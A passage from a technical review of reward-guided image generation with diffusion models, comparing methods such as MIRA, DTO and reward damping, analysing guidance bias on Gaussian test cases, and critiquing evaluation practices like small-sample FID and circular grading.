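GPT-4o also compared each method with the base model. When the reward was Aesthetic Score, it chose MIRA over the base model for 60% of the 45 prompts (27) and DNO over the base model for 42% (19). The standard error is about 7.5 points, so neither result is clearly different from chance. When the reward was brightness or darkness, it chose MIRA over the base model for about 90% of prompts.

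GPT-4o's instructions cover both reward and realism, so its win rates combine the two with unknown weights. GPT-4o is given the name of the reward and told to choose the image that "maximizes the reward without compromising adherence to the prompt". This should favour DNO, and it means that MIRA's 91% for brightness partly measures brightness itself. The instructions also include, at lower priority, a preference for soft, natural lighting and a warning against oversaturated, oversharpened, all-white or all-black pictures. These are DNO's typical faults, so this part favours MIRA. GPT-4o doesn't receive the actual scores and has to judge by eye which image has the higher Aesthetic Score.

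Another test compared MIRA with four methods that generate several candidates, with the same running time for each method. Two of them, FK Steering and DAS, are particle methods, which drop weak candidates and copy promising ones during sampling. CoDe selects among candidates at intervals. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred MIRA.

| MIRA compared with | Aesthetic Score | Darkness | Brightness |
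|---|---|---|---|
| FK Steering | 57.78% | 75.56% | 73.33% |
| DAS | 37.78% | 77.78% | 80.00% |
| CoDe | 55.56% | 73.33% | 77.78% |
| Best of 50 samples | 53.33% | 80.00% | 82.22% |

DAS won 28 of the 45 aesthetic comparisons and MIRA 17, but that lead could be chance, as could MIRA's smaller leads over the other three methods. So MIRA had no clear advantage on Aesthetic Score when the others had equal time. It had a clear advantage on darkness and brightness, presumably because a gradient can move beyond what the base model already produces, whereas selection can't. MIRA also needed about 9 gigabytes of memory, compared with more than 20 for FK Steering, DAS and CoDe.

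### A stricter constraint on the noise

Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, report that a strict enough constraint on the noise can prevent exploitation. They observe that noise of the right length can still contain a pattern, such as a faint letter A, that affects the image. Real noise has no pattern, so its strength is spread evenly over all frequencies, from broad gradients to fine grain.

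Their method uses this property at every update:

1. A Fourier transform splits the reward gradient into frequencies and groups them into blocks of B = 16 values.
2. The program finds the nearest set of values whose magnitudes in each block add up to (√π/2) · B and whose squared magnitudes add up to B. These are the averages for real noise.
3. It transforms the result back and uses it as the update.
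4. After the update, it applies the same projection to the noise.

This is like a shell constraint with many small shells instead of one. The noise for FLUX.1-schnell, a one-step generator, has 65,536 values and 2,048 blocks. The extra computation takes 0.04% of the running time.

The table shows results after 200 updates with Aesthetic Score as the reward. MPGR, an earlier method from the same group, penalizes the noise frequencies.

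| Method | Aesthetic Score (steering) | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 5.99 | 0.219 | 0.296 | 0.830 |
| No constraint | 7.01 | 0.213 | 0.268 | 0.408 |
| DNO's penalty | 7.02 | 0.218 | 0.286 | 0.700 |
| MPGR | 7.13 | 0.220 | 0.292 | 0.754 |
| White-noise projection | 8.91 | 0.220 | 0.299 | 0.855 |

Unconstrained optimization lowers all three held-out scores, a sign of exploitation. The projection raises the steering reward by 2.9 and keeps the held-out scores at or slightly above their starting values. It dominates every other optimized row, except for a near tie with MPGR on PickScore.

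Hwang and Sung also varied the weight of the older penalties. Doubling the weight of DNO's penalty from 2 to 4 brought PickScore to 0.220 and HPS v2 to 0.298, both above the scores of the unoptimized images, and lowered Aesthetic Score only from 7.02 to 6.99. So even DNO's penalty can work well with the right weight, at least on FLUX. The highest weight they tried, 4, gave the best held-out scores for all three penalties in the sweep, so a higher weight might have done better.

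The projection's advantage is smaller at equal reward. After 60 updates it reached an Aesthetic Score of 7.12 with a PickScore of 0.220, practically the same as MPGR after 200 updates. At that reward its advantage is speed, since it took 70 seconds and MPGR took 236. It can also reach much higher rewards without an obvious loss.

In a larger test with 1,000 prompts and PickScore as the reward, the projection again gained the most. Held-out HPS v2 rose from 0.286 to 0.315, but HPS v2 and PickScore use the same size of CLIP network. Aesthetic Score, which uses a different one, fell slightly, from 5.71 to 5.62.

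Hwang and Sung have no human ratings, and their evidence on realism is weak. The FID between optimized and unoptimized images was 26.8, compared with 14.5 between two unoptimized sets. They interpret the difference as genuine improvement, but FID shows only that the images changed. They also didn't test MIRA, and their result on a one-step FLUX model may not hold over 100 steps of Stable Diffusion v1.5.

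*NoiseTilt* (2026) agrees that penalties such as DNO's give no guarantee, but objects that exact projection distorts noise that was already normal. In real noise, the sum of squares in a block of 16 has a standard deviation of 4 around its mean of 16, and the projection removes all this variation. In Hwang and Sung's own measurements, the projection moves ordinary noise by up to about 15% of its length. *NoiseTilt* instead allows a range of values for each quantity.

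### Optimizing the whole path

*Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) optimizes the network's noise predictions as well as the starting noise. Its method, DTO, doesn't calculate gradients through the network, so it takes 17 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion v1.5, compared with 427 seconds for DNO.

Each of its ten rounds first changes the starting noise and all the predictions in the direction that raises the reward. The sampler then runs the network again and mixes each optimized prediction ε with the network's fresh one, ε′:

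ε̂ = ε′ + wₜ(ε − ε′)

The weight wₜ is 1 − t/T in the noisier half of sampling and 1 in the other half.

The mixing seems to provide all the protection. In common samplers, the final image is a weighted sum of the starting noise and the predictions, so the reward's gradient with respect to each of them is its gradient with respect to the image, times a constant. Without mixing, DTO is therefore equivalent to gradient ascent on the final image with a different step size.

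Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on 400 prompts, with HPS v2 (multiplied by 100) as the reward. VQAScore uses a vision-language model to assess whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

| Method | HPS v2 (steering) | PickScore | VQAScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.48 | 20.72 | 70.36 | 0.015 |
| Ascent on the final image | 34.06 | 22.24 | 74.20 | 0.255 |
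| DTO without mixing | 44.49 | 23.42 | 71.42 | −0.038 |
| DTO | 40.75 | 23.41 | 79.20 | 0.702 |

The two versions without mixing are effectively a weak and a strong run of the same unprotected method, and DTO's reward falls between theirs. DTO scores far higher than either on VQAScore and ImageReward, so running the unprotected method at a lower strength probably couldn't match it. Mixing reduces the gain in HPS v2 by 18%, but it also lowers FID against photographs from 236 to 131, close to the base model's 135. PickScore didn't reflect the damage, since it was 23.42 for the noisy, unmixed images and 23.41 for the protected ones.

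DTO's advantage over selecting the best of several samples is much smaller on the held-out scores than on the reward it optimises. On Stable Diffusion 3, DTO raised HPS v2 from 29.7 to 43.8, while selecting the best of ten samples raised it to 32.1. ImageReward was 1.289 for DTO versus 1.269 for selection, and VQAScore was 85.4 versus 85.0. Neither difference is statistically significant, so most of the extra HPS v2 brought no measurable benefit on these two scores. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, with enough samples to equalise the running time, DTO scored slightly higher than selection on both.

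With CLIPScore as the reward, DTO raised CLIPScore from 29.5 to 45.6 on Stable Diffusion 3 but left HPS v2 and PickScore unchanged. ImageReward rose from 1.105 to 1.128, but selecting the best of ten samples gave an ImageReward of 1.216 with a CLIPScore of only 32.0. DTO raised VQAScore from 83.9 to 88.6, slightly more than selection did.

Two annotators rated 50 images per method from 1 to 5 for overall quality. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the averages were 3.00 for the base model, 3.31 for best-of-ten selection, 3.33 for DNO and 3.60 for DTO. On Stable Diffusion 3, the base model averaged 4.04, best-of-ten selection 4.14 and DTO 4.26; DNO was not tested. With so few raters and no error ranges, the order is only suggestive. DNO, steered by HPS v2, scored above the base model. This fits the MIRA user studies, where DNO did much better with HPS v2 than with Aesthetic Score.

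## Tests where the correct distribution is known

When a remedy lowers the reward, it helps to know how much reward ideal guidance would have reached. Ideal guidance samples from the reward tilt, which nobody can calculate for photographs. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, by Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, for the result that exact tilting is NP-hard even with certain quadratic rewards. A fast method that works in every case therefore probably doesn't exist.

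With simple enough data, though, the tilt has an exact formula. *Diffusion models for Gaussian distributions* (2024) notes that Gaussian data let researchers account for every sampling error, even if the data have no practical interest themselves. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) also tests samplers on known distributions and names the approximate guidance term as the main source of error. Lee and Lee's crossed-lines test used a known data distribution too, but it checked only whether samples stayed on the lines, not whether they followed the tilt.

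### The exact tilt and the one-sample estimate

If the base model draws an image x with probability density p(x), the reward tilt has the density

p̃(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(λ · r(x))

where r is the reward and λ the guidance strength. Among all distributions with the same average reward, the tilt is the closest to the base model in KL divergence. It therefore gives the best possible reward–fidelity curve, as long as fidelity means closeness to the base model.

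To sample from the tilt, the program has to push each noisy image xₜ along the gradient of log h(xₜ), where

h(xₜ) = average of exp(λ · r(x₀)) over the clean images x₀ that could have produced xₜ

In practice, programs can't compute the average of exp(λr), so they estimate it from one or a few sampled guesses at x₀. With a single guess, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves λ · r(x₀). Over many small steps the randomness averages out, and the image follows the average of λr when it should follow the logarithm of the average of exp(λr).

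Dandapanthula and Boffi work out what this does to Gaussian data when the reward is −‖x − a‖², which is highest at the point a. The average push from one guess is then exactly λ times the gradient of the reward at x̂₀, the clean-image estimate. The results therefore also cover the shortcut of putting x̂₀ straight into the reward, provided the sampler weights its steps in the same way. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes this shortcut as widely used.

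### Overshoot and collapse

In this section, σ denotes the variance of the data along one direction, not the standard deviation. Exact guidance moves the mean along that direction by a fraction 2λσ/(1 + 2λσ) of the distance to the reward's peak and reduces the variance to σ/(1 + 2λσ). At λσ = 1, the mean moves two thirds of the way to the peak and a third of the variance remains.

The one-sample estimate moves the mean by a fraction

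√(πλσ) · exp(−λσ) · erfi(√(λσ))

and leaves a variance of σ · exp(−2λσ). Here erfi is a standard function, the imaginary error function, with erfi(1) ≈ 1.65. At λσ = 1 the mean moves about 1.08 of the way, slightly past the peak, and only 0.14 of the variance remains. The table applies the same formulas to other strengths.

| λσ | Distance moved, exact | Distance moved, estimate | Variance left, exact | Variance left, estimate |
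|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 19% | 83% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 72% | 50% | 37% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
| 2 | 80% | 128% | 20% | 2% |

Weak guidance is almost correct. As guidance gets stronger, the mean first passes the peak at λσ ≈ 0.85. It overshoots by at most about 28% and moves back towards the peak at very high strengths, but the variance keeps shrinking exponentially.

These formulas also give the average reward. If the peak lies two standard deviations from the base model's mean, the average reward in units of σ is −5.00 for the base model, −0.78 for the exact tilt and −0.16 for the estimate. A perfect remedy would therefore lower the reward by 0.62, or 13% of the estimate's gain over the base model. An exchange rate would include this drop as a loss, even though faithful guidance at this strength would never have reached the higher reward. The estimate's excess reward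 arises because its samples cluster more tightly around the peak than samples from the exact tilt.

The samples are far too alike, but looking at them one at a time wouldn't reveal this error. Each lies about two standard deviations from the base mean, where the base model does sometimes produce samples.

Some losses of reward still count against a remedy. Exact guidance can also reach a reward of −0.16 at about four times the strength, where its KL divergence from the base model is 2.2, compared with 2.9 for the estimate. A good remedy should therefore be able to recover the lost reward at a higher strength and still diverge less from the base model than the estimate does.

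### Damping compared with a lower constant strength

Dandapanthula and Boffi's remedy, reward damping, puts back the division that practical guidance leaves out, using the variance vₜ that remains in the clean image:

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λvₜ), with vₜ = σ(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²σ)

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean image). With λ = σ = 1, the strength starts at 0.33, reaches 0.5 halfway and 0.83 at three quarters, and ends at 1. If the data have the same variance in every direction, this schedule gives exactly the right guidance without extra computation. *GLASS Flows* (2025) recommends tuning a time-varying strength by hand, whereas damping requires choosing only one number, σ.

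No constant strength gets both the mean and the variance right. In the λσ = 1 example, 44% of the nominal strength moves the mean by the right amount but leaves 41% of the variance, compared with 33% under the tilt. At 55%, the variance is right, but the mean moves too far, 77% of the way.

However, these errors are small. In the two-standard-deviation example, plain guidance at 47% of the nominal strength has the same average reward as the tilt, and its KL divergence from the base model is about 1% higher. In a single direction, then, reducing the guidance strength is nearly as good as a perfect remedy, at least at this reward. At the higher reward of −0.16, the gap was much larger, with a KL divergence of 2.9 for plain guidance and 2.2 for the tilt.

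The constant works less well when the data vary more in some directions than in others. To move the mean correctly, it would have to be 88% of the nominal strength where λσ = 0.1, but only 8% where λσ = 10. Any value in between steers too little in the narrow directions and still collapses the wide ones. Damping with a single σ has a similar weakness, because the schedule is exact only for directions with that variance. Dandapanthula and Boffi report that this damping restored the spread of two-dimensional data whose variance was three times as large in one direction as in the other, but the variance of photographs is much more uneven.

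Using more guesses per step also helps, but with diminishing returns. The distance between the results with k guesses and those with one guess grows no faster than √(log k), so going from 8 guesses to 1,000 less than doubles the possible correction. On FLUX.1-dev, eight guesses took 37 to 76 seconds per image, compared with 11 to 23 seconds for one guess.

Damping doesn't fix every look-ahead method. Flow map reward guidance evaluates the reward on the single image the noise-free sampler would reach from xₜ. At λ = σ = 1, it moves the mean 96% of the way and leaves 0.2% of the variance. No single schedule of guidance strengths can correct both errors.

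### Choosing between modes

Data often fall into separate clusters, or modes, such as foxes facing left and foxes facing right. The exact tilt gives more weight to modes with higher reward. The one-sample estimate usually can't, because its guess tends to come from the mode the image is already moving toward, so another mode with higher reward has almost no influence.

Dandapanthula and Boffi prove this for an extreme case with two equal modes, one on the left and one on the right. The reward is constant on each side, 0 on the right and −R on the left. The tilt puts a share 1/(1 + exp(−λR)) of the samples on the right. Practical guidance puts half of them there however large R is, because a constant reward has no gradient.

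Best-of-n selection solves this by running the sampler n times and keeping the sample with the highest reward. All n samples land on the left with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the selected sample is on the right with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. In a simulation, 50.2% of single samples ended on the right, compared with 93.1% for best-of-4. Selection can also overshoot the tilt. With λR = 2, the tilt puts 88% of samples on the right. Best-of-3 nearly matches this, but best-of-8 puts 99.6% there.

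A checkerboard test combines both problems. The base model samples evenly from 18 squares, and the reward is a smooth bump with a maximum of 1, centred on one point. One can easily get exact samples from the tilt by drawing points from the squares and accepting each with probability exp(λ(r − 1)). The table, from Dandapanthula and Boffi's project page, gives the results at λ = 10. Spread is the sum of the variances in the two directions.

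| Method | Mean reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| One guess | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Eight guesses | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best-of-4 with damping | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Here practical guidance gets too little reward and too much spread, the reverse of the single-Gaussian result, because many samples stay in distant squares. Best-of-4 without damping has the highest reward, but its spread is less than a quarter of the correct value. Adding damping brings both reward and spread close to their correct values. It lowers the reward by 0.058, almost all of which was in excess of the correct reward.

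The last row is weaker evidence for damping than it appears. Plain best-of-2 matches the tilt's reward and comes near its spread, with half as many samples. The last row also has two adjustable settings, n and σ, which the experimenters could tune by comparing the result with the correct distribution, whereas someone steering an image model doesn't know the correct distribution. The table also omits damping without selection, so it doesn't show the effect of damping alone.

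### From Gaussians to FLUX

For photographs, the evidence on damping is mainly example images. Besides the blue fox and the candlelit artist, Dandapanthula and Boffi show three prompts steered with ImageReward. In the one with an archaeologist brushing old paper talismans, the pictures made without guidance or guided without damping look unnatural or have no brush, while the damped ones look more natural and include it. The damping setting differs between the three prompts. Most of the computing time went into testing settings, prompts and earlier versions of the method.

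The published settings suggest a simpler explanation for some of these pictures. Most of the damped runs use λ = 100 with σ = 0.01. With these values, the formula gives a guidance strength of 33 when the image is 90% noise and only 37 when it is 20% noise. The sampler applies guidance at five of its 28 steps, beginning near the start. If those five are consecutive, damping amounts to plain guidance at a constant strength of about 33. The plainly guided fox uses a strength of 100. The settings also include a lower-strength run at 50, but the written results don't discuss it, and a fair test would have used 33.

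The program also rescales every gradient to the same length, so λ becomes a step size and no longer has the meaning it has in the tilt.

The only table of FLUX results covers mode selection. The prompt asks for a diner with a neon sign that includes the word "ECLIPSE", and the reward comes from a vision-language model's answer to whether the word is clearly readable. The table lists that model's average probability of "yes" over 20 images per method.

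| Method | Single image | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| One guess | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Eight guesses | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| One guess with damping | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Plain guidance lowered the reward it was meant to increase. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, but reward exploitation would have raised the reward. Damping avoided the drop, though its advantage over no guidance is within the margin of error. Selection accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and with 16 images to choose from, the sampling method made little difference.

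The size and direction of the bias depend on the shape of the reward. Takakura and colleagues point out that for Gaussian data and a linear reward, the one-sample estimate has no bias at all. To a first approximation, the quantity that exact guidance follows is

log h ≈ λ · (average reward) + (λ²/2) · (variance of the reward)

where the average and variance are over the clean images that could have produced xₜ. The one-sample estimate leaves out the second term. With the quadratic reward, the variance is smallest near the peak, so the missing term would have held the image back. With a linear reward on Gaussian data the variance is the same everywhere, and leaving it out changes nothing.

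Blueness is a linear function of the pixels, so the blue fox fits the theory less well than it first appears. The bias could still be the cause, since photographs aren't Gaussian and FLUX works on compressed images, but the Gaussian result doesn't predict this. For a learned reward such as ImageReward, the missing term might weaken the correct push in some places and strengthen it in others, while damping can only weaken the push.

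Ordinary samplers may also overshoot less than the formulas imply. The formulas assume a noise schedule under which the final image is independent of the starting noise. That schedule needs unlimited noise at the start, so practical samplers use milder ones. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that these milder schedules produce an opposite error, shifting the mean too little and leaving too much variance.

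### A reward known by construction

In an older experiment, the true reward is known but the distribution is not. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization*, replaced the last layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, with random weights that output a single number. This number was the true reward by definition, and it turned out to be higher for colourful natural scenes than for dull ones. They used it to score the CIFAR-10 photographs, added a little noise to the scores, and trained a second network to predict the noisy scores. They then used this network to steer Stable Diffusion v1.5 towards a target reward.

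Li and colleagues tried five targets, from 1 to 16, at each of five guidance strengths, and generated 100 images per combination with the prompt "A nice photo". Higher targets raised the predicted reward but also widened the gap between the predicted and true rewards. That gap measures exploitation directly, without human raters or a held-out scorer, but they report it only in a plot. In their examples, higher targets gave brighter colours and eventually worse images.

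A companion test on artificial data shows the danger more clearly. The data had 64 dimensions but lay in a 16-dimensional subspace, and the true reward included a penalty for leaving it. As the target reward increased, the true reward at first rose almost in line with it, then peaked and fell as samples left the subspace. The test involved training a new model to generate data for a given reward, so it is only indirect evidence about guiding a frozen model.

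The size of the gap for a modern preference model is hard to predict. Li and colleagues' reward network was trained only on 32-pixel photographs, so it was probably inaccurate on Stable Diffusion's output even before steering. This inaccuracy could explain a constant gap, but not one that grows with the target. Preference models are trained on images much more like the ones they steer, which should delay the problem. But one network can probably imitate another more easily than it can imitate human taste, so the experiment may understate the gap.

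The Gaussian tests isolate errors in the sampler, because their reward is correct, while this test isolates errors in the learned reward. Steering photographs with a learned reward can involve both, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. Li and colleagues didn't test any remedies, but a constructed reward would be a good way to do so, because an experimenter could match two methods on predicted reward and then compare their true rewards.

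Images can lose realism even when the reward is known exactly. In *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built a reward in the same way and steered Stable Diffusion v1.5 with it directly, so there was no learned copy to exploit. The reward rose and levelled off, at a higher value when guidance was stronger, while the images changed from photographic scenes to abstract, stylised ones. The random network didn't measure realism, so the reward gave no incentive to preserve it.

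Guo and colleagues also prove that if the data lie in a flat subspace and the denoiser is exact, a gradient that passes through x̂₀ stays within the subspace. The ordinary guidance update then already does what manifold projection is meant to do. This guarantee no longer holds if the reward's gradient is added without passing through the denoiser, and in their simulations doing so pushed samples much further from the subspace. Trained denoisers only approximate an exact one, which may be why the gradients of DPS still strayed from the manifold in the tests by He and colleagues.

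## Reporting choices that flatter a remedy

For photographs, there is no exact tilt to check a remedy against, so how good it looks depends heavily on which experiments its developers run and which results they report. Lee and Lee surveyed 17 papers from 2022 to 2025 that each introduce a guidance method. Two report precision and recall, and the same two use the recommended 50,000 images for FID. At least four have a high risk of circular evaluation. According to the survey, none combines a sweep over guidance strengths with a measure that can detect off-manifold samples.

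The survey has some inconsistencies. Its text gives four papers with systematic sweeps in one place and three in another, while its tables mark four (TFG, SAG, PAG and SEG). SAG and PAG are also the two papers that report precision and recall, the only measures the survey counts as manifold-aware. The claim that no paper combines a systematic sweep with a manifold-aware measure can therefore hold only if both papers measured precision and recall at a single strength. According to the survey, most papers compute FID on 1,000 to 2,048 images, but its table lists six such papers, half of the 12 that give a number.

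Lee and Lee are also promoting their own protocol. Their survey has a column for child FID, which they introduce in the same paper, so no earlier paper could have a tick there. Their own row has a tick for 50,000 images, although each guided setting in the bird benchmark has 9,152. They rate their risk of circular evaluation as low, although both of their bird classifiers are EfficientNets trained on the same photographs.

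Reporting on reward guidance is worse than these totals suggest, because the totals include SAG, PAG and SEG, which steer through the network's attention layers and use no reward. None of the remaining papers reports precision and recall, and only TFG, a framework that unifies several guidance methods, has a systematic sweep. The survey rates TFG as having a high risk of circular evaluation.

### One guidance strength

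Lee and Lee's own deblurring results show how misleading it can be to report a single strength. They used DPS to steer their base models towards sharp versions of blurred photographs. The table gives LPIPS, the feature distance from the original photograph, where lower is better.

| Guidance strength | DiT | SiT | PixelFlow | JiT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.664 | 0.349 | 0.298 | 0.574 |
| 4 | 0.660 | 0.480 | 0.256 | 0.296 |
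| Each model's best | 0.377 | 0.340 | 0.253 | 0.228 |

PixelFlow and SiT are far ahead of JiT-H at strength 1, but JiT-H comes first when each model is at its best tested strength. JiT-H scored best at 16, the highest strength in its sweep, so it might have improved further at higher strengths.

These are base models, but the same thing can happen with remedies because their strengths have no common unit. *DiffRGD* used strengths of 0.1 for DSG, 10 for FreeDoM and 30 for DiffRGD in its segmentation test. Running each method at its own best strength helps when there is only one score to optimise, but a trade-off between reward and realism has no single best point.

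### An overdriven or untuned baseline

A remedy for excessive guidance looks best when compared with a baseline that uses far too much guidance. In *Manifold-Optimal Guidance*, Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) study classifier-free guidance, which has no external reward but also damages images at high strengths. At each step, their method reduces the guidance to a tenth along the direction in which the base model's probability rises fastest. A second version, Auto-MOG, also sets the guidance strength automatically.

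In their main comparison, Stable Diffusion XL runs at a guidance scale of 15. A smaller test on 3,000 images includes lower scales:

| Method | FID | HPS v2 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance, scale 5 | 26.05 | 28.55 | 33.95 |
| Plain guidance, scale 7.5 | 25.90 | 28.70 | 34.10 |
| Plain guidance, scale 10 | 26.15 | 28.50 | 33.85 |
| Plain guidance, scale 15 | 26.29 | 28.42 | 33.62 |
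| Plain guidance, falling from 15 to 1 | 25.80 | 28.65 | 33.90 |
| Auto-MOG | 25.10 | 29.36 | 34.67 |

Plain guidance does better on all three scores at guidance scales of 5, 7.5 and 10 than at 15. Lowering the scale from 15 to 7.5 gives 33% of Auto-MOG's improvement in FID, 30% in HPS v2 and 46% in CLIP score. Jia and colleagues deserve credit for testing the lower scales, and Auto-MOG still beats every version of plain guidance in the table.

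Auto-MOG's remaining lead may be smaller than it looks. At scale 15, plain guidance has identical HPS v2 and CLIP scores in this test and in the main comparison, which used far more images for the CLIP score. Auto-MOG, however, scores 0.36 higher on HPS v2 and 0.47 higher on CLIP in this test than in the main comparison. With Auto-MOG's scores from the main comparison, plain guidance at scale 7.5 trails by 0.30 on HPS v2 and 0.10 on CLIP.

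The ImageNet comparison has a more serious problem, because plain guidance at a suitable strength already achieves a much better FID than the remedy. Auto-MOG lowers DiT's FID from 19.14 to 8.78 at a guidance scale of 4, but Lee and Lee put the same model's published FID at about 2. People may still prefer individual images made at a higher scale, but FID isn't a good measure of that preference.

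The paper runs some baselines at excessive guidance scales, but it runs Stable Diffusion 3.5 at the officially recommended 4.5, where Auto-MOG lowers FID from 22.13 to 18.10. It runs FLUX.1 at 4.0 in the main table, although the appendix gives 3.0 as the recommended value.

Ten expert raters also compared Auto-MOG with two other remedies, APG and CFG++. Jia and colleagues chose guidance scales between 7.5 and 15 for this study "to maximize the visibility of off-manifold artifacts", even for DiT and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which ran at 4 and 4.5 in the main comparison. Raters preferred Auto-MOG in 57% of comparisons with APG and 60% of those with CFG++, and some of the rest were ties. These results are evidence about repairing badly over-guided images and may not apply to ordinary settings.

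A weak baseline can also flatter a remedy. *DiffRGD* ran DPS without tuning it, which probably explains much of why projection overtook DPS when the number of steps fell. The researchers took more care with ADMMDiff. They found that its public code skipped the inner-loop gradient recalculation that the published algorithm requires, so they corrected the code and tuned its settings.

It is harder to tell which method benefits from their settings for DSG. In the face-matching test, they ran it at a guidance rate of 0.025, while Yang and colleagues, who developed DSG, used 0.05. The lower rate should worsen DSG's match scores but improve its realism scores.

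The remedy usually gets more tuning than its rivals because its developers know it best. Giving every method the same number of trial settings would reduce this advantage. The developers should choose settings on one group of prompts and report results on another, because the best of 20 settings on the test prompts will look good partly by luck.

### The steering network as grader

The survey's table rates five papers as having a high or very high risk of circular evaluation: FreeDoM, Universal Guidance, MPGD, TFG and FK Steering. Most of the papers with a low rating either restore damaged photographs, where the original is available for comparison, or use no reward at all. The risk is therefore concentrated in papers that steer with a neural network, which are also the papers where exploitation is most likely.

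*DiffRGD* scores its face-matching test with ArcFace, the face-recognition network that also steers the images. On this measure, DSG reduces the mismatch to 0.340, from FreeDoM's 0.557. A paper that adds an independent scorer should still report the ArcFace score so that readers can compare methods at the same steering reward.

Comparisons judged by a language model or by people can also be biased. In the MIRA study, for instance, the instructions to GPT-4o named several of the rival method's typical faults.

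### Too few images

FID computed from a limited number of images is too high on average, even if the reference statistics are exact. Part of the error arises because the average of n images differs randomly from the true mean μ_g, which adds Tr(Σ_g)/n to the expected FID.

The covariance usually causes a larger error. FID subtracts 2 · Tr((ΣᵣΣ_g)^½). Random errors in Σ_g lower the average of this square root, just as the average of √0 and √2 is less than √1, so FID subtracts too little.

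Using very few images also limits the rank of the covariance matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which it can show variation. For n images, the rank is at most n − 1. FID uses 2,048 features, so a covariance matrix estimated from 150 images has no variance in at least 1,899 directions, and even a perfect generator would appear to lack variety in all of them.

A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose real and generated features have the same mean and a variance of 1 in each of D = 2,048 independent directions. The true FID is 0, but for n ≤ D the expected estimate is at least

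2D · (1 − √((n − 1)/D))

This is about 2,990 for 150 images and 1,240 for 1,000. Real Inception features vary much more in some directions than in others, so the actual bias is far smaller, but it has the same cause.

The bias doesn't fully cancel when two methods use the same number of images, because it is larger for the method whose images vary more. In the simple case, let the generator's standard deviation be g in every direction. The correct value is 1, but with 150 images the estimated FID is lowest at g ≈ 0.27, so a remedy that removed almost three quarters of the spread would get the best score. The effect should also be weaker with real features, but small samples can still favour a method that makes repetitive images.

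The face-matching test offers a practical example, since two papers ran FreeDoM and DSG on the same kind of task with 100 denoising steps.

| Study | Images | FreeDoM FID | DSG FID | FreeDoM KID | DSG KID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 | 39.61 | 34.29 | 0.0165 | 0.0092 |
| *DiffRGD* | 150 | 127.05 | 95.27 | 0.032 | 0.014 |

FreeDoM's FID is more than three times as high in *DiffRGD* as in the other paper, although its face mismatch is nearly the same (0.557 against 0.545). DSG's advantage over FreeDoM grows from 5 FID points to 32, so anyone comparing the papers directly might think DSG is six times as effective in *DiffRGD*.

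Sample size can't explain all of this, because KID has no sample-size bias and is also 1.5 to 1.9 times as high in *DiffRGD*. *DiffRGD* reimplemented both methods in a different codebase and used a different guidance rate for DSG, and its reference images may also differ. FID is about three times as high, a much larger increase than KID's, as one would expect if the small sample added to these other differences.

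Yang and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.212 and an FID of 21.19 for DPS when inpainting 1,000 faces with about 92% of the pixels missing. *DiffRGD* tests DPS on an easier inpainting task, with 70% of the pixels missing. Its images are closer to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.153, but the FID is about twice as high, at 42.68.

The bias remains even when there are enough images to avoid the rank limit. In *Manifold-Optimal Guidance*, plain guidance on Stable Diffusion XL at scale 15 has an FID of 22.29 on 30,000 images and 26.29 on 3,000, while Auto-MOG has 21.60 and 25.10. Changing the number of images therefore changes FID much more than adding the remedy does.

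*DiffRGD* uses bootstrapping to make its scores more robust. For the restoration tests, it draws 100 images at random from the 150, computes the score, repeats this 100 times and reports the average. This is a reasonable way to see how much a score depends on which images were included, but it doesn't remove the bias. The FID from each draw is too high on average, so the mean over all the draws is also too high on average.

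Bootstrapping may even increase the bias. It normally draws with replacement, so a draw of 100 from 150 images contains only about 73 different ones. That could help explain why the bootstrapped FIDs for segmentation-guided faces were about 7 points higher than the FIDs from a single set of 100. The paper also marks differences as statistically significant. If the test treated the 100 draws as independent experiments, it overstated the evidence, since repeated draws add no new images.

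Requiring 50,000 images from every paper would be unrealistic. DiffRGD takes 32 seconds per restored photograph, so a single graphics card would need about 19 days to produce that many for one setting of one task. A faster check is to compute the FID of an equally large set of real photographs against the same reference. If 150 real faces score 80, a remedy that scores 95 is close to the best possible result. Papers with small samples should also report KID, which will still be noisy but not biased upward.

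### A convenient reference set

The choice of reference set can determine whether guidance appears to help or harm. In the bird benchmark, raising SiT's guidance strength from 0 to 2 increased its FID against ImageNet from 5.1 to 12.5 but lowered its FID against bird photographs from 41.6 to 34.9. A paper could therefore report severe damage by printing only the ImageNet scores, or a clear improvement by printing only the bird scores.

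The reference that most flatters a remedy is often the base model's own output, as in the MIRA study, because a remedy that hardly steers stays close to it. A better report gives the distances from both the base model's output and photographs of the intended subject, along with the unguided model's score on each.

### Unmatched compute

According to the survey, only three of the 17 papers (SAG, PAG and NAG) fully match the number of network evaluations between methods, and none of the three uses a reward. TFG repeats denoising steps, so it can use up to 16 times as many evaluations as a single pass through them.

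*DiffRGD* discloses its computation but emphasises the most favourable comparison. For faces, it reports a 2.8-fold speed advantage over ADMMDiff, the slowest method in the test.

| Method | Forward passes per face | Backward passes per face | Average seconds |
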